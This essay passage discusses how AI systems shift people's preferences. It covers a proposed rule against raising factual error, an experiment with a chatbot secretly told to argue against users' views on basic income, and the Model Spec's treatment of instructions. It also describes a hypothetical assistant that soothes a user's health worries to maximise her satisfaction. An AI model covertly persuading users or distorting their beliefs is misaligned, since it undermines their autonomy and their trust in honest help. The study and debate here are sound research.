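In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that software will change people's preferences and propose limits on how it may do so. It should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper values, and avoid outcomes that she would reject looking back. It should limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. It should also avoid actions that are expected to increase the factual error in any belief that affects her preferences.

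In symbols, if *E*(*b*) is the error in a belief *b*, the last rule requires that

expected *E*(*b* at the next step) ≤ *E*(*b* now)

for every such belief. One way to measure the error is to square the gap between the person's confidence in a claim and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose Bob gives a 2% chance to the claim that the moon landings were staged, and a week of videos raises this to 90%. His error rises from 0.02² = 0.0004 to 0.9² = 0.81, so the rule forbids the videos. A nudge that gets Diana off the couch without misleading her passes.

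The rule therefore separates two cases that look identical in Carroll and colleagues' numbers, without requiring a judgment about whether ordinary Bob or tired Diana is the true self. It also does not require software to correct every error. An assistant could leave alone the shopper whose faith in Bayer aspirin relieves her headaches, as long as it did not strengthen a false belief. Kanwal and Tran limit the rule to factual errors, exclude moral disagreement, and advise caution where the evidence is poor.

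Even so, the rule mostly postpones the question of true goals. Software can change what people want without telling them anything false. A feed that showed only true stories about immigration could change votes by drawing attention to the subject, as the official figures may have done in France. The rule would permit this unless the stories left readers with a false impression, for example about how common some crime is.

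To apply the rule, the software must also identify which of a person's preferences are derived and which beliefs they depend on. Suppose a man dislikes a politician who is falsely rumoured to have taken a bribe. The rumour matters if his dislike depends on it, but not if he would dislike the politician anyway. Clicks alone will not reveal this, so someone would have to ask him what he believes and what he would think of the politician if the rumour were untrue.

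The rule is also only a limit on what the software may do. Within their limits, Kanwal and Tran want the software to maximise an estimate of the person's "true experienced well-being", which includes both flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. Someone has to decide what flourishing is, how much influence is too much, and what development to compare it with. They suggest that a tutoring program might be compared with a human tutor. They acknowledge that these are normative choices and that their list of limits is not the only possible one. The factual rule seems a good minimum standard, since few people would knowingly agree to be misled, but it is not enough to determine which changes in a person's goals are improvements.

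### What a persuasive chatbot changes

Recent evidence on persuasion shows how hard such a rule would be to check. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some voters to a chatbot that, for the next eight weeks, argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

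The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the first effect could be due to chance. Hidden persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. Four in ten people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did receive the arguments moved only about twice as much as the whole group.

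The large effect comes from a survey taken straight after the conversation, so some of it may not have lasted. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot present social media favourably. The chatbot's effect on users' attitudes fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 over three weeks.

The researchers measured attitudes by asking people whether the government should provide a basic income, whether they supported $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on. The first two questions describe policies, and people's views on them depend largely on what they think the payments would cost or do to employment. The third is closer to a basic preference about how society should treat people, but someone may still disagree only because she thinks a guarantee would bankrupt the country. The scale combines all three answers and includes no questions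 about costs or employment. If a supporter turned against the payments, her score would fall whether she had learned something about their cost or come to care less about poverty.

The direction of the changes does little to show whether people were correcting errors. The open conversation made supporters less favourable by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents more favourable by 0.22. Both groups could have been correcting errors, if each had previously heard only the arguments for its own side. But a skilled advocate who argued whichever side the researchers assigned would produce the same pattern without correcting anything.

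To find out, researchers could ask about estimates and limits separately, as in the better trial for knee patients. Before and after the conversation, people would say how many workers they think would leave their jobs if everyone received $1,500 a month, and how many departures they would accept to end poverty. Evidence on employment could then show whether any revised estimates were more accurate.

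Small effects can still be illegitimate. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and may object to the process even when they accept the result. They cite the view that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. A chatbot with secret instructions could interfere in this way while making only true statements. In the experiment, people with the hidden persuader were slightly more likely to call the platform biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so some of them apparently noticed the influence and objected to it.

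### Instructions and what people value

An assistant has evidence that a feed lacks, because its users tell it what to do. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In explaining its approach to the document, OpenAI said it wanted models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It did not want them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone.

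In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. This makes instructions evidence of a person's values, much as stated values are in medicine, and "ordinarily" allows for cases in which they mislead. This describes how a good human assistant works better than simple obedience does. An assistant who knew that the bottle contained petrol would not pour the man a drink from it just because he asked.

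It is harder to apply when a person's instructions conflict. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Both instructions are clear, and the assistant has to decide whether the second withdraws the first or is what the first was meant to guard against. It could have asked her at the start how to handle a change of mind, for example by making her wait 20 minutes, as some of the phone users had to.

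Why she changed her mind also matters. Alice's doctor may have told her she has recovered and can eat what she likes. Or the assistant may have spent months soothing her worries, because its developers trained it to maximise her satisfaction and she was happier when she did not think about her health. The assistant has broken Kanwal and Tran's rule if she is still ill but now believes she is well. It has not broken the rule if she knows she is ill and has merely stopped minding, although the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.
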